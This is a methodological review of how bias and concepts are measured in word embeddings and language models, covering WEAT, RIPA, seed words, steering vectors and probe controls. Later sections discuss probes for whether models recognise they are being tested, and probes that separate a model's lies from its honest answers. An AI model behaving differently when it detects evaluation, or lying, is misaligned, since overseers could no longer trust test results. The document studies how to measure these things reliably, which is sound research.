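In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings and Its Impact on Bias Metrics*, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022) kept the real sentences and changed only the frequency of one attribute word. They deleted random sentences containing "he" until it occurred a million, 100,000 or 10,000 times, while "she" stayed above three million. Random deletion should not change the kinds of sentences "he" appears in, so it should not change the word's associations either. They then scored more than 4,000 words by their cosine similarity with "she" minus their cosine similarity with "he".

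The effect depended on the training method. With word2vec, mainly the frequent words moved. With FastText, a related method, every frequency group moved towards female as "he" became rarer, until all the words scored female. GloVe scores changed the most, because frequent words moved towards "she" and rare words towards "he". When "he" was rare enough, "war", "battle" and "art" scored as more female than "hostess", and "lioness" tended to score as more male than "wrestler". The pattern was similar for the pairs "african" and "european", and "rich" and "poor".

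These changes are extreme. In the last step "she" is about 330 times as common as "he", whereas in the real Wikipedia "he" is about three times as common as "she". An ordinary gender test should be affected much less. The danger is greater when researchers compare a common group name with a rare one, or texts from different decades.

Word frequency could also affect the test on first names. Caliskan and colleagues had to drop some African American names because they were too rare in the text. If the remaining African American names were still rarer than the European American names, and unpleasant words were rarer than pleasant ones, frequency alone could have produced part of the effect size of 1.41. Running the same lists on shuffled text would show how much of the effect came from frequency.

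### Simulating words with no bias

The permutation test does not protect against this. It measures how often a random split of the target words would give as large a difference, and a real difference in frequency between the groups can produce a very small p-value. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Uncertainty in Word Embedding Bias Estimation*, argue that the test also fails at its intended purpose of ruling out chance.

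One study simulated two groups of eight target words and two lists of eight attribute words. It drew every cosine at random from the same normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.08, so there was no bias to find. The study highlighted one unusual case with an effect size of 1.27 and a p-value of 0.0086. It then ran 10,000 simulations and reported that about 38% gave an effect size at least as extreme.

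The 38% figure can't be right. Their plot includes effect sizes well beyond 2, which the formula doesn't allow, and the p-value of 0.0086 means that fewer than 1% of splits were as extreme. For this set-up, the effect size converts exactly into the t statistic of an ordinary two-group comparison, and the correct share is about 0.8%.

The same conversion shows how often large effect sizes occur by chance. With eight words per group, about one unbiased simulation in eight gives an effect size beyond 0.8 in either direction, and about one in twenty gives one beyond 1. So with lists this short, a "large" effect is weak evidence by itself. The p-value does account for this. Caliskan and colleagues' weakest result, an effect size of 1.06 for mathematics and the arts, had a p-value of 0.018.

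With some word lists, chance alone can produce even larger effect sizes. *From co-creation to technical bias detection methods*, a 2026 paper that applies WEAT to Icelandic embeddings, reports an effect size of −1.36 for one test, with a p-value of 0.83. This means that about one random split in six gave a result at least as negative. The paper marks this result as "no bias detected", along with another whose effect size was 0.03.

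Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak object more broadly that WEAT treats averages as if they were data. Each word's association is an average over many cosines, and the later steps ignore how much those cosines vary. This does no harm in their simulation, because the noise in the cosines also makes the averages vary, and the permutation test accounts for that. It matters more for real word lists, because the test reshuffles the target words but keeps the attribute words fixed, so the p-value doesn't measure how the result would change with eight other words for "career".

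### A Bayesian alternative and its control words

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak propose to model individual cosine distances, where cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity. Their model gives each target word four average distances, one for each kind of attribute word: words from the stereotype of its own group, words from the stereotype of another group, neutral words, and neutral words about people. They assume that the averages for different target words are similar, so the estimates for words with few data also draw on data from the other words. They start with a wide range of plausible averages centred on a distance of 1, update it with the data, and report a range that has an 89% probability of containing each average.

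They applied this to lists for gender, race and religion and to two of the WEAT tests, using embeddings from Google News, GloVe and Reddit. The ranges were fairly wide, and the kind of attribute word was a weak predictor of distance. For religion, attributes from a group's own stereotype were not systematically closer to that group's words than attributes from other groups' stereotypes in any of the three embeddings. For flowers and insects, the expected attributes were somewhat closer, but the difference from neutral words was very small.

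In the Reddit embedding, gendered words such as "he" and "aunt" were close to gender stereotypes in general, and the model provided no evidence that they were closer to the stereotypes of their own gender. Their average distance was about 0.6 from the stereotypes of either gender, compared with about 0.9 for both kinds of control words. Comparing only the distance to their own gender's stereotypes with the control words would have suggested strong bias.

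Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak conclude that short word lists usually give no strong reason to claim systematic bias, which is a weaker finding than evidence that there is no bias. They compare groups mainly by whether their ranges overlap, which they admit is crude. Two ranges can overlap even when the data clearly favour a difference between the groups.

Control words also help interpret a different measure, the average cosine distance that Manzini and colleagues used for their Reddit embeddings. For religion it was 0.859, a similarity of 0.141, which they treated as a bias to be reduced. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak found that 44% of the similarities between religious words and neutral words were further from zero than 0.141. The comparison is a little unfair because single similarities vary more than averages do. But Manzini and colleagues had no neutral words, so they couldn't tell what average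 an unbiased list would give.

### RIPA, a score that the text can check

Ethayarajh and colleagues' replacement for WEAT is the relational inner product association, or RIPA, which grew out of their proof about removing a gender direction from an embedding. For a word w and a pair such as woman and man, it is

RIPA = w · (x − y) / |x − y|

This is the projection from the shared recipe, except that w keeps its original length. A neutral word, for which w · x = w · y, now scores exactly zero no matter how common x and y are. With several pairs, the direction is the first principal component of their differences.

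The main advantage of RIPA is that researchers can predict it from the training text. If a word2vec-style embedding reproduced the text's statistics exactly, RIPA would be proportional to the logarithm of p(w|x) / p(w|y), which compares how often w appears near x and near y. Researchers can calculate this from word counts, and any gap between the predicted and measured RIPA comes from the embedding method.

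Ethayarajh and colleagues made this comparison for embeddings trained on Wikipedia, using ten gender pairs. They ignored the sign of each word's score, so the averages show how gendered the words are in either direction:

| Words | Number | Average in the text | Average in the embedding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gendered by definition, such as queen | 164 | 0.231 | 0.522 |
| Stereotyped, such as nurse | 68 | 0.253 | 0.450 |
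| Other words, chosen at random | 200 | 0.125 | 0.119 |

The randomly chosen words were no more gendered in the embedding than in the text. Most of the vocabulary is like them, so training does not make words more gendered in general, but it does amplify the associations of stereotyped words. "Nurse" went from −0.190 in the text to −1.047 in the embedding, where negative means female. "Doctor" went from −0.135, which is slightly female, to −0.059, which is closer to neutral.

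Ethayarajh and colleagues attribute the amplification to indirect similarity. Toronto and Melbourne are close in an embedding because they appear in similar contexts, even if they rarely appear together. In the same way, "nurse" can move closer to "woman" because the two share many neighbouring words.

The comparison relies on two estimated constants, and a wrong value could rescale one column relative to the other. The random words make this less worrying, because rescaling would have changed their average too. A bigger problem is that the stereotyped words came from Bolukbasi and colleagues' analogies, which an embedding had produced. That favours words whose gender associations embeddings exaggerate, so the amplification may be smaller for stereotyped words in general.

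When there is no bias, RIPA is also exactly zero only if the embedding reproduces the text perfectly. A test on shuffled text would show how close to zero it stays in practice. RIPA's scores still depend on the choice of word pair. Ethayarajh and colleagues expected king and queen to give almost the same scores as man and woman, but Zhang and colleagues found that RIPA was not robust to changing the pair.

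### Removing the effect and nothing else

The general rule is to compare the score on the real data with the score on data from which the effect has been removed. Removing the effect without changing anything else is difficult.

Khadilkar, KhudaBukhsh and Mitchell (2021), in *Gender bias, social bias, and representation*, used WEAT on the English subtitles of 1,400 Bollywood and Hollywood films and found that bias had fallen over 70 years. To check that the embedding method had not produced their results, they randomly flipped the gendered pronouns in the subtitles and retrained the embeddings. The WEAT score fell to 0.016 ± 0.039, and they concluded that their results were reliable.

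The check shows that the procedure returns about zero on some data without bias. But male pronouns outnumber female ones in the original subtitles, and if each pronoun is equally likely to end up male or female, the flipping makes "he" and "she" about equally common. It would then remove the frequency difference along with the bias, so we can't tell from a low score which of them produced the original result. A better check would keep the number of each pronoun and shuffle them among the sentences. This matters for the historical trend because a change in the balance of pronouns over the decades could by itself have changed the score.

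Tests on language models need the same care. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a test that Bai and colleagues adapted from the Implicit Association Test, in which a model labels each word in a list with one of two groups. If the groups are men and women, the score is the share of career words labelled "men" plus the share of family words labelled "women", minus 1. The score is correctly zero for a model that labels at random (0.5 + 0.5 − 1) and for one that always answers "men" (1 + 0 − 1). But if the labels are first names, a model that only pairs common names with common words could still score above zero, so the names and words should be matched for frequency.

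The test-awareness direction built from 16 pairs of prompts is harder to check, because randomizing the labels does not rule out confounds such as prompt length. For this baseline, researchers would swap the labels "test" and "everyday" at random within the pairs, build a new direction, and repeat this many times. If these directions separate new test prompts from everyday ones as well as the real direction does, the result means nothing. But if the test prompts are also longer, random swapping breaks the link with length too, so a direction that encodes only length would easily beat the baseline. To detect this, researchers would have to build a second direction from pairs of everyday prompts, one long and one short, and see how well it separates the same new prompts.

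## Choosing the words or prompts that define a concept

An association test can score zero on unbiased text and still give different results for "he" and "she" than for "man" and "woman". The method shared by these tests, probes and steering vectors has no rule for choosing the gender pair, or the prompts that represent "this is a test". In both fields, the choice of contrast set can reverse a result.

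### Ten gender pairs and 320 professions

Zhang and colleagues used each of Bolukbasi and colleagues' ten gender pairs, such as she/he, mother/father and Mary/John, to label 320 professions in the Google News embedding as leaning male or female. They compared four measures: projection onto the difference between the two gender words, the first step of WEAT, RIPA, and a count of how many of a word's 100 nearest neighbours lean each way. With a single gender pair, projection and the WEAT step give identical scores.

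Kappa measures how much the ten pairs agree on a label, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no more than chance. It was 0.45 for projection and the WEAT step, 0.42 for RIPA and 0.29 for the neighbour count. Even on the better measures, only about a quarter of the professions kept the same direction with all ten pairs. On RIPA, "surgeon" is male with the pair "she" and "he" but female with "woman" and "man". Replacing "man" and "woman" with "king" and "queen" reversed the direction of 91 of the 320 professions.

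Such reversals matter because they are not limited to words with scores close to zero. On average, switching to a different gender pair moved a profession's score by more than one standard deviation of the vocabulary's scores in 66% to 71% of cases.

No word pair worked best for every category. On the projection measure, "mother" and "father" did best at matching personality traits to their stereotypical gender (kappa 0.45), while "woman" and "man" did little better than chance (0.07). For animal names with a built-in gender, such as "hen" and "rooster", "woman" and "man" scored 0.54 and "mother" and "father" scored 0.23. Capitalization and plurals also affected the results. Labels from "gal" and "guy" barely agreed with labels from "Gal" and "Guy" (0.03), and with "she" and "he" as the pair, "surgeon" leaned male and "surgeons" leaned female.

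### Why similar directions disagree

The average cosine of 0.5 between the differences within the ten pairs sounds reassuring, since random words average 0, but it is an angle of 60°. A word's score is positive if the word lies on one side of the plane at right angles to the direction. Two directions have two such planes, and any word that falls between them gets opposite signs. For a randomly oriented vector and two directions at an angle θ,

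chance of opposite signs = θ / 180° (or θ/π in radians)

| Cosine between the directions | Angle | Chance of opposite signs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 8° | 4.5% |
| 0.9 | 26° | 14% |
| 0.5 | 60° | 33% |
| 0.37 | 68° | 38% |
| 0 | 90° | 50% |

If professions carry gender information that the ten pairs share, the pairs should agree on professions more often than on random vectors. They do, but not by much. With half the words on each side, disagreement one time in three corresponds to a kappa of 0.33, compared with the 0.45 and 0.42 that Zhang and colleagues found. If all ten directions had a cosine of exactly 0.5 with one another, they would all give a random vector the same sign with probability 2/11, or 18%, compared with about a quarter of the professions.

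### Where the words come from

Researchers call the words in a contrast set "seeds". In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 seed sets from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers reused seeds from earlier bias research, seven extracted them from the text under study, six borrowed them from the social sciences and five picked them by hand. Some papers used several of these methods. The rest of the seeds came from dictionaries, census data and crowd workers.

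Many word lists didn't isolate the concept they were labeled with. A list for domestic work included "mom" and "mum", so a test of whether women are associated with domestic work would partly compare female words with other female words. A list of unpleasant words included "cancer", which some texts may mention more often in connection with one group than another. Two lists of surnames, one meant to represent Black Americans and the other White Americans, both contained Harris and Robinson.

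Antoniak and Mimno then imagined a scholar who wants to know whether women are portrayed more negatively in reviews of some book genres than others. They took six lists of female words from published papers and measured how close each was to a set of unpleasant words. The lists gave similar results in reviews of romances, but the results varied widely in reviews of history and biography, so the scholar's conclusion would depend on the list. *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022), an independent replication, reproduced most of their results.

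How the words are paired can matter too. The first principal component of Bolukbasi and colleagues' ten differences accounted for far more of the variation than any other component. When Antoniak and Mimno shuffled the pairing of female and male words in an embedding of *New York Times* articles, no component dominated. But with pairs for social class, such as richest and poorest, shuffling produced a component that explained more of the variation than the one from the sensible pairing. A dominant component therefore doesn't prove that the contrast was well chosen. Averaging the differences avoids the problem, because the average is the same however one pairs the words.

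The words for a concept's opposite should be chosen as carefully as the words for the concept itself. *Semantic projection* (2018) placed things on scales such as small to big and compared the results with people's ratings, in 52 combinations of category and scale. The median correlation was 0.47 when the direction ran between the words for the two ends of the scale. It fell to 0.18 with only the words for the "more" end and to zero with only the words for the "less" end. *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments* (2024) still described the way pairs of opposite words are chosen as ad hoc, and used human ratings to correct the resulting directions.

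### What proved stable

Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, came to a more favourable view. They used 23 gender pairs and three collections of text. For each collection and each of two training methods, they trained 32 embeddings that differed only in the random numbers used in training. They then tested three kinds of reliability:

| Kind of reliability | What they varied | Result |
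| --- | --- | --- |
| Test-retest | The random numbers used in training | Acceptable for most words, worse for rare ones |
| Internal consistency | The gender pairs, or the words in a list such as "arts" | Mostly acceptable, but dependent on the text |
| Inter-rater | The scoring rule | Low |

Their finding that gender pairs are mostly consistent seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues. But they used Cronbach's alpha, which measures the reliability of the average over all the pairs. If any two of n pairs give scores that correlate at r, and the scores vary about equally, then

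alpha = n·r / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

With 23 pairs, a correlation of 0.1 gives an alpha of 0.72, above the usual threshold of 0.7, and a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.96. So the average of 23 gender pairs can be repeatable even when a single pair is a poor measure. Du and colleagues did not test validity.

### Prompts have the same problem

Researchers who study language models often use only a few prompts per concept. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) mapped 240 character traits by having a language model write five pairs of system prompts for each. One prompt in each pair encourages the trait and the other discourages it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* uses 16 pairs of prompts, and each pair presents one task in two framings.

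Changing the prompts can greatly change the direction. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained truth probes on the same tasks with and without an instruction to judge correctness. For fact-recall tasks, the two directions were almost at right angles, and probes trained on one kind of prompt often did much worse on the other.

Steering vectors that point in different directions can have similar effects. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built steering vectors for 36 behaviours of Llama 2 7B with seven types of prompt. Vectors from the same questions but different prompt types had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, while vectors from the same prompt type but different samples of a few hundred questions had similarities above 0.99. Yet all seven types moved the answers the intended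 way on average, and none was clearly best. Two vectors may share the part that affects the answer and differ in everything else. However, steering moved about a third of the individual answers the wrong way.

Some directions change less when the prompts change. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) built vectors from four kinds of cue. In one model, three of them had pairwise cosines of 0.49 to 0.82, and the fourth did not align with any of them. Those vectors came from different layers. Vectors built at a common layer had average cosines of 0.71 to 0.88 in three models. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted one vector for evil from descriptions, another from dialogues and a third from stories, and all three made the model's text significantly more evil. The effect of wording should therefore be measured for each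 concept.

### Thirty-six framings of the same text

The most thorough test of prompt wording comes from research on whether models are aware of being tested. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, studied 15 models and reported that larger models are more aware of being tested. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, did not find this pattern in 11 models. In the Gemma 2 family, the probe did worse as the models got bigger.

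In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) asked whether wording alone could produce such a disagreement. He wrote six framings that announce an evaluation, such as a trial watched by an oversight team, and six that describe ordinary use, such as a private chat. He paired each evaluation framing with each ordinary one, which gave 36 combinations. The task text was identical in every framing, so the difference between the average activations could come only from the framings.

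He scored each direction on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which both earlier studies had also used. Half are test questions and half are requests from real users. He first computed the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test question projects further along the direction than a randomly chosen user request. An AUROC of 0.5 means that the direction does not separate the two groups. The final score is the absolute difference between the AUROC and 0.5, taken at the layer where it is largest.

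Here are the scores for the four main models, all from the Qwen2.5 family, with the oversight framing and three different framings of ordinary use:

| Framing of ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log model size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An agent partway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A request from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
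| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher using only the first row would report that awareness grows with size, and one using only the last would report that it shrinks. Across all 36 combinations, the correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 and was positive in 21 and negative in 15.

That range is weak evidence on its own, because four points can easily line up by chance. If the scores had nothing to do with size, every correlation between −1 and +1 would be about equally likely. Noël got better evidence by splitting the 400 prompts into halves and calculating each combination's trend separately on each half. The two sets of trends correlated at 0.78, which corresponds to a reliability of 0.87 for the full set. So each framing combination has its own trend, which shows up again on different test prompts.

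Noël repeated the experiment on six Qwen3 models and four OLMo-2 models. Both positive and negative trends appeared again, but positive ones were more common, at 67% of the combinations for Qwen3 and 83% for OLMo-2.

The directions also differed. Across ten models, two directions from different framing combinations had an average cosine of 0.37, so they would give a random vector opposite signs 38% of the time. Two directions from the same framings but different task texts had an average cosine of 0.9995, partly because the task text is the same on both sides of each contrast and largely cancels out. Directions from two halves of Manek's contrast set, whose questions vary more, had a cosine of 0.93.

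The 0.37 slightly overstates how well the directions agree, because it includes combinations that share one of their two framings. Noël attributes 27% of the variation in direction to a part common to all the combinations, 40% to the evaluation framing and 32% to the ordinary-use framing. Two combinations that share neither framing should therefore have a cosine of about 0.27, which means opposite signs 41% of the time. But the common part shows that the 36 directions are related.

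Wording may still not explain why the two earlier studies disagreed. Noël points out that both published correlations fall within his range, but his range covers nearly every possible correlation. The two studies also seem to have used the same contrast set, 203 questions from work by Jord Nguyen and colleagues. They differed in their models and possibly in the chat template, the standard text that surrounds a user's message. Chaudhary and colleagues found that changing the template substantially changed one model's score. Noël's experiment still shows that wording can reverse the trend, so a trend from a single contrast set isn't trustworthy.

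### More framings or more test items?

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, is a way to find which choices make a score unreliable. It treats each choice, such as the framing or the set of test items, as a source of variation. In Noël's data, differences between the four models account for 0.8% of the variance in scores.

Some of the remaining variance is harmless for ranking models. If a framing raises every model's score equally, the order stays the same. The trouble comes from interactions, meaning that one framing favours one model and another framing favours a different one. For scores averaged over k framings and n sets of items, the generalizability coefficient is

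Eρ² = M / (M + F/k + I/n + R/(k·n))

M is the variance between models, F is the variance from models responding differently to different framings, I is the variance from models responding differently to different sets of items, and R is the remaining variance. The coefficient is near 1 if new framings and items would rank the models the same way, and near 0 if the ranking depends mostly on which framings and items were chosen. A common target is 0.80, but Noël got 0.018 for one framing and one set of items.

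Noël divided the 400 prompts into four sets of 100. If we set M to 1, his results imply that F is about 46 and I about 3.4. With one framing and unlimited items, the terms with n disappear, but F stays:

1 / (1 + 46) = 0.021

With four sets of items and unlimited framings, F disappears instead:

1 / (1 + 3.4/4) = 0.54

Collecting more test prompts therefore hardly helps, because it measures the effect of one arbitrary framing more precisely. Writing more framings helps a lot, though on these four models it would not reach 0.80 without more items too.

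These numbers are rough because they come from only four models. A low coefficient can also mean that the models are really alike. If the four Qwen2.5 models were about equally aware of being tested, differences between them would account for little of the variance even with an excellent measure. On OLMo-2, the model accounted for 13% of the variance and the coefficient was 0.26, much better but still far below 0.80. The number of framings needed is just as uncertain. Noël estimates that 9 are needed if models differ as much as the published scores suggest, 10 on OLMo-2, and 56 evaluation framings in a stricter analysis of Qwen2.5.

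Wording doesn't always matter this much. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) applied the same theory to language models given three styles of prompt and found that the style contributed little variance compared with other sources.

### Scrambled labels and a word count

Noël also ran the null baseline that randomly swaps the two labels within each pair. He applied it to Manek's contrast set and four of Manek's models, using both prompt formats in the published code because it was unclear from the code which one had produced the results. The directions from the swapped labels scored between 70% and 116% of the published values. These scores are high because each is the best across many layers, and a deviation from 0.5 in either direction counts as success.

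With one format, one of the four models scored at least two standard deviations above the baseline. With the other format, two others did, so no model did with both. The published score for the 7B model, 0.190, was below the average scrambled score in both formats (0.220 and 0.203).

The test prompts also have a problem, because a classifier using only which words a prompt contains, and no language model, separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC of 0.993. Words such as "choices" identify the multiple-choice test questions, and words such as "write" and "message" identify the user requests. A direction that responds only to multiple-choice format could therefore score well here. The classifier's result doesn't show that the probes rely on such words, and unlike the probes, the classifier learned from labelled examples of these same prompts.

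Chaudhary and colleagues' finding that larger models tend to score higher is the one published claim that has held up so far. Choosing the best layer inflates every score, and it could inflate the scores of large models more because they have more layers. When Noël subtracted an estimate of this effect, the correlation between score and size in their data fell only from 0.60 to 0.56. He could not run the scrambled-label test on their models, so their result has passed only one of the checks.

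Manek's other main finding, that larger models represent test awareness in earlier layers, was less well supported. When Noël resampled the test items, the best layer typically moved across about a quarter of the network, and in one case across 83% of it. Several layers score almost equally well, so small changes in the data decide which scores highest. The shift to earlier layers in larger models may be real, but this method can't locate the best layer precisely enough to show it.

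None of this settles whether models represent being tested. Noël tested the procedure for measuring it, and leaves the question about the models open.

### How to sample, cross and report contrast sets

Choosing prompts starts with deciding which rewordings express the same concept. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, recommends fixing the definition and then varying only features that are irrelevant to it, such as the order of instructions or the output format. A rewording that adds a new criterion measures a different concept, so averaging it with the others would mix the two. Near-identical rewordings make a measure look more stable than it is. Kishore suggests using six to ten versions and having two experts confirm that they are equivalent.

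By this standard, some of Noël's framings may describe different concepts. Being watched by an oversight team differs somewhat from competing on a leaderboard, and a model could respond to one but not the other. Where framings disagree for that reason, using a narrower name, such as "awareness of being monitored", would be better than averaging across them.

Researchers should write several versions of each side of the contrast and combine every version of one side with every version of the other. Six versions of each side require only twelve short texts and give 36 combinations. Based on Noël's figures, if two researchers each did this with their own texts and averaged the 36 resulting directions, their two averages would have a cosine of about 0.70, compared with 0.27 if each used a single combination. But the 36 combinations are not independent samples, because they reuse the same twelve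 texts. Treating them as independent more than doubled Noël's coefficient for the full design.

Using many wordings also works for tests that ask the model directly. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) shows a model a transcript, asks 20 differently worded questions about whether it comes from an evaluation, and uses the share of "evaluation" answers as the score.

A report should include the full text and score of every framing, since an average hides the spread. It should also state the small technical choices. Noël tried 12 versions of the published procedure that all fit its description but differed in details such as which layers and tokens to include. These differences accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other source in that analysis. Researchers should settle all these choices before they look at the trend.

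A highly reliable score can still measure the wrong thing. Kishore shows this with simulated ratings of how appropriate students' written requests are. The average over four prompts and three models had a reliability coefficient of 0.93 and agreed with human raters as well as the humans agreed with one another. But Kishore had built in a bonus for longer answers, and neither check revealed it. It appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between model and human scores with answer length. If every test framing is more formal than every everyday framing, averaging over all of them will also produce a stable direction that partly measures formality.

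## Finding out what a probe's accuracy is due to

A direction can track something other than the concept it is named after, even if it keeps its scores when the prompts are reworded and outperforms directions fitted to scrambled labels. There are four other explanations to check, starting with the easiest to test. The probe may have memorised its training items. Surface features of the text, such as its length or vocabulary, may be enough to separate the examples. Any large network might give the same accuracy, even an untrained one. Or the direction may track a property that usually accompanies the concept, such as the probability the model assigns to an answer. This last possibility has caused the most trouble for probes that are supposed to detect truth and deception.

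### Control tasks and selectivity

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studied probes that label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. The probes used the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018, and were right about 97% of the time. But most words have the same part of speech in most sentences, so a probe could do well by recognising each word and memorising its usual label, without using any grammatical information that ELMo had computed.

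To measure this, Hewitt and Liang made a control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might be number 12 in every sentence. Grammar is no help with such labels, so a probe can only learn them by memorising. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
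| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes look equally good on the real task, but the large nonlinear one could have got most of its accuracy by memorising. Its low selectivity makes its accuracy weak evidence about ELMo, though it doesn't show that the probe did memorise. On a second task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically, a large nonlinear probe learned the random rules slightly better than the real grammar (93.0% against 92.3%).

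Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because words are easier to identify there.

Linear probes are therefore safer than nonlinear ones, but the 71.2% shows that they can memorise a lot too. Memorising is easiest when there are few examples. A probe with 3,072 weights and only 32 training prompts can almost always fit any labels perfectly, so its accuracy on those prompts is uninformative.

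A control task only works if the same items appear in both the training and test data. If every prompt is different, the probe can't predict random labels for new prompts, so the control comes out at chance however much the probe has memorised. Researchers then have to assign the random labels to something that does repeat, such as the source of each prompt. Suppose the prompts for a test-awareness probe come from ten test sets and ten collections of everyday requests. Researchers could give each of the 20 sources a random label, train the probe on some prompts from each source and test it on others. If the probe learns these labels about as well as it learns "test" and "everyday", it may only be recognising the sources.

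### Surface features

*Rift* (2026) trains a linear probe to separate a small model's lies from its honest answers, using 12 facts each from geography, science and history. The data has an obvious surface difference, because every lie comes from a prompt that invites the model to play a fiction game and every honest answer comes from a short, direct question. The paper notes that the probe may have learned to recognise the fiction-game template. Training on geography and testing on science cannot rule that out, because both use the same template.

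The usual check is to compare the probe with the best classifier one can build from surface features alone. In the last section, a classifier based only on which words a prompt contained could sort the test-awareness prompts almost perfectly. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) develops this check for a different problem, finding out whether a benchmark's questions were in a model's training data. The idea is to train a probe to separate suspect questions from questions that can't have been in the training data. If the model has memorised the suspect questions, its activations might differ between the two sets.

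But the two sets of questions often differ in other ways. In several popular collections, the texts in the training data are older than those that were not, so they differ in topic and style. Earlier researchers found that a classifier with no access to the model could separate them well. One published probe reached an AUROC of 0.698 on such a collection, where 0.5 is chance. The same method reached only 0.540 and 0.519 on models that their developers had deliberately trained on some benchmark questions, with no difference in date between the seen and unseen questions.

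Braun combines four kinds of information in the surface classifier:

- the average of the model's token embeddings, before any layer has processed them
- short sequences of characters
- simple measurements such as length, punctuation and the share of digits
- how predictable the text is to a second model that has not seen any of the candidate training data

The last of these makes the control strict, because many other methods use predictability to detect memorised text. Braun also reads the activations before the model processes the answer. A probe that reads them afterwards could be detecting that the model can answer the question, which it might be able to do without having memorised it.

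The gap between the probe's accuracy and the surface classifier's is not reliable evidence of memorisation. Braun tested it on simulated data with no memorisation. With 96 surface features, the gap wrongly indicated memorisation in 3% of runs, and with 1,200 features it did so in 99%. The texts were no more alike than before, but the classifier had to estimate more weights from the same number of questions, so it estimated them less well and its accuracy fell from 65% to 57%. A researcher could therefore get a positive result by adding useless features to the surface classifier.

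Braun's remedy is to compare layers with one another. If the surface classifier scores B and the probe scores 0.65 at an early layer and 0.70 at a middle one, then

(0.70 − B) − (0.65 − B) = 0.05

whatever B is. But this assumes that surface features are equally readable at every layer. When Braun made them more readable in later layers, false positives rose to 72%. He therefore added a comparison between two groups of questions that the model had not seen, chosen to differ on the surface about as much as the suspect and unseen questions do. Subtracting the pattern across layers for these two groups brought false positives back to 5% in the simulation.

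Real models were harder to test because the size of the correction depended on how Braun happened to divide the unseen questions. It varied 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as the null baseline. Once he allowed for this, the p-value of his one significant result rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745. He found no memorisation, even in models whose developers had put benchmark questions in the training data once or twice.

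A surface baseline is an estimate, so it needs an error range, just as the probe's score does. It also covers only the features that someone thought to include. When researchers can write their own test data, removing the surface difference is better than subtracting its effect. For *Rift*, that would mean using the fiction template for both honest answers and lies.

### Random networks

Alain and Bengio's probes did better on an untrained network than on the image itself, so accuracy can come from the network's architecture rather than from anything it has learned. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) explains that a wide network computes many different curved functions of its input, even when its weights are random. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of these functions, and with enough of them, some weighted sum will come close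 to almost any smooth function of the input.

They showed this in a simulation where each input was made by passing two hidden numbers through 256 fixed, random cosine functions. A small network received only the 256 results. They measured how much of the variation in the hidden numbers a linear probe could predict from the network's output. With random weights, this share rose towards 100% as the network got wider, and was nearly 100% at a width of about 100. At that width, the probe's accuracy no longer distinguished a random network from a trained one.

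A reverse test could. Instead of predicting the hidden numbers from the network, it predicts the network's output from the hidden numbers. Suppose a network has five outputs that vary equally. One equals the hidden number, and the other four are uncorrelated with it. A probe can read the number perfectly from the first output, but the number predicts only one fifth of the variation in all five, so the reverse score is 0.2. In the simulation, networks with 1,024 outputs gave these results:

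| Network | Forward score | Reverse score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random weights | about 1 | about 0.2 |
| Trained to report the hidden numbers | 1.000 | 0.784 |
| Trained in the same way, with a penalty on large weights | 1.000 | 0.994 |

The penalty matters because reading a number from a direction in which the outputs hardly vary requires large weights. Penalising large weights therefore pushes the network to make the number account for more of the variation in its outputs.

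The real models in the study process images, not language. Kutluozen and colleagues drew scenes with four people and two animals and tried to read their positions from DINOv3, a vision model. The forward score was 0.88 for the trained model and 0.33 for an untrained copy, or 0.66 when they tuned the probe better for the copy. The reverse score was 0.18 for the trained model and 0.02 for the untrained copy. It could not reach 1, because 12 position coordinates can't account for all the variation in 768 outputs. In one of the two drawing styles, the trained model reached 35% of the possible maximum and the untrained copy 5%. The probes also worked better across drawing styles on the trained model, with a correlation of 0.65 against 0.23. Training had clearly added something, but the positions were far from the main thing the model represented. On two simpler sets of images, the trained model's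 reverse score was lower than the untrained copy's.

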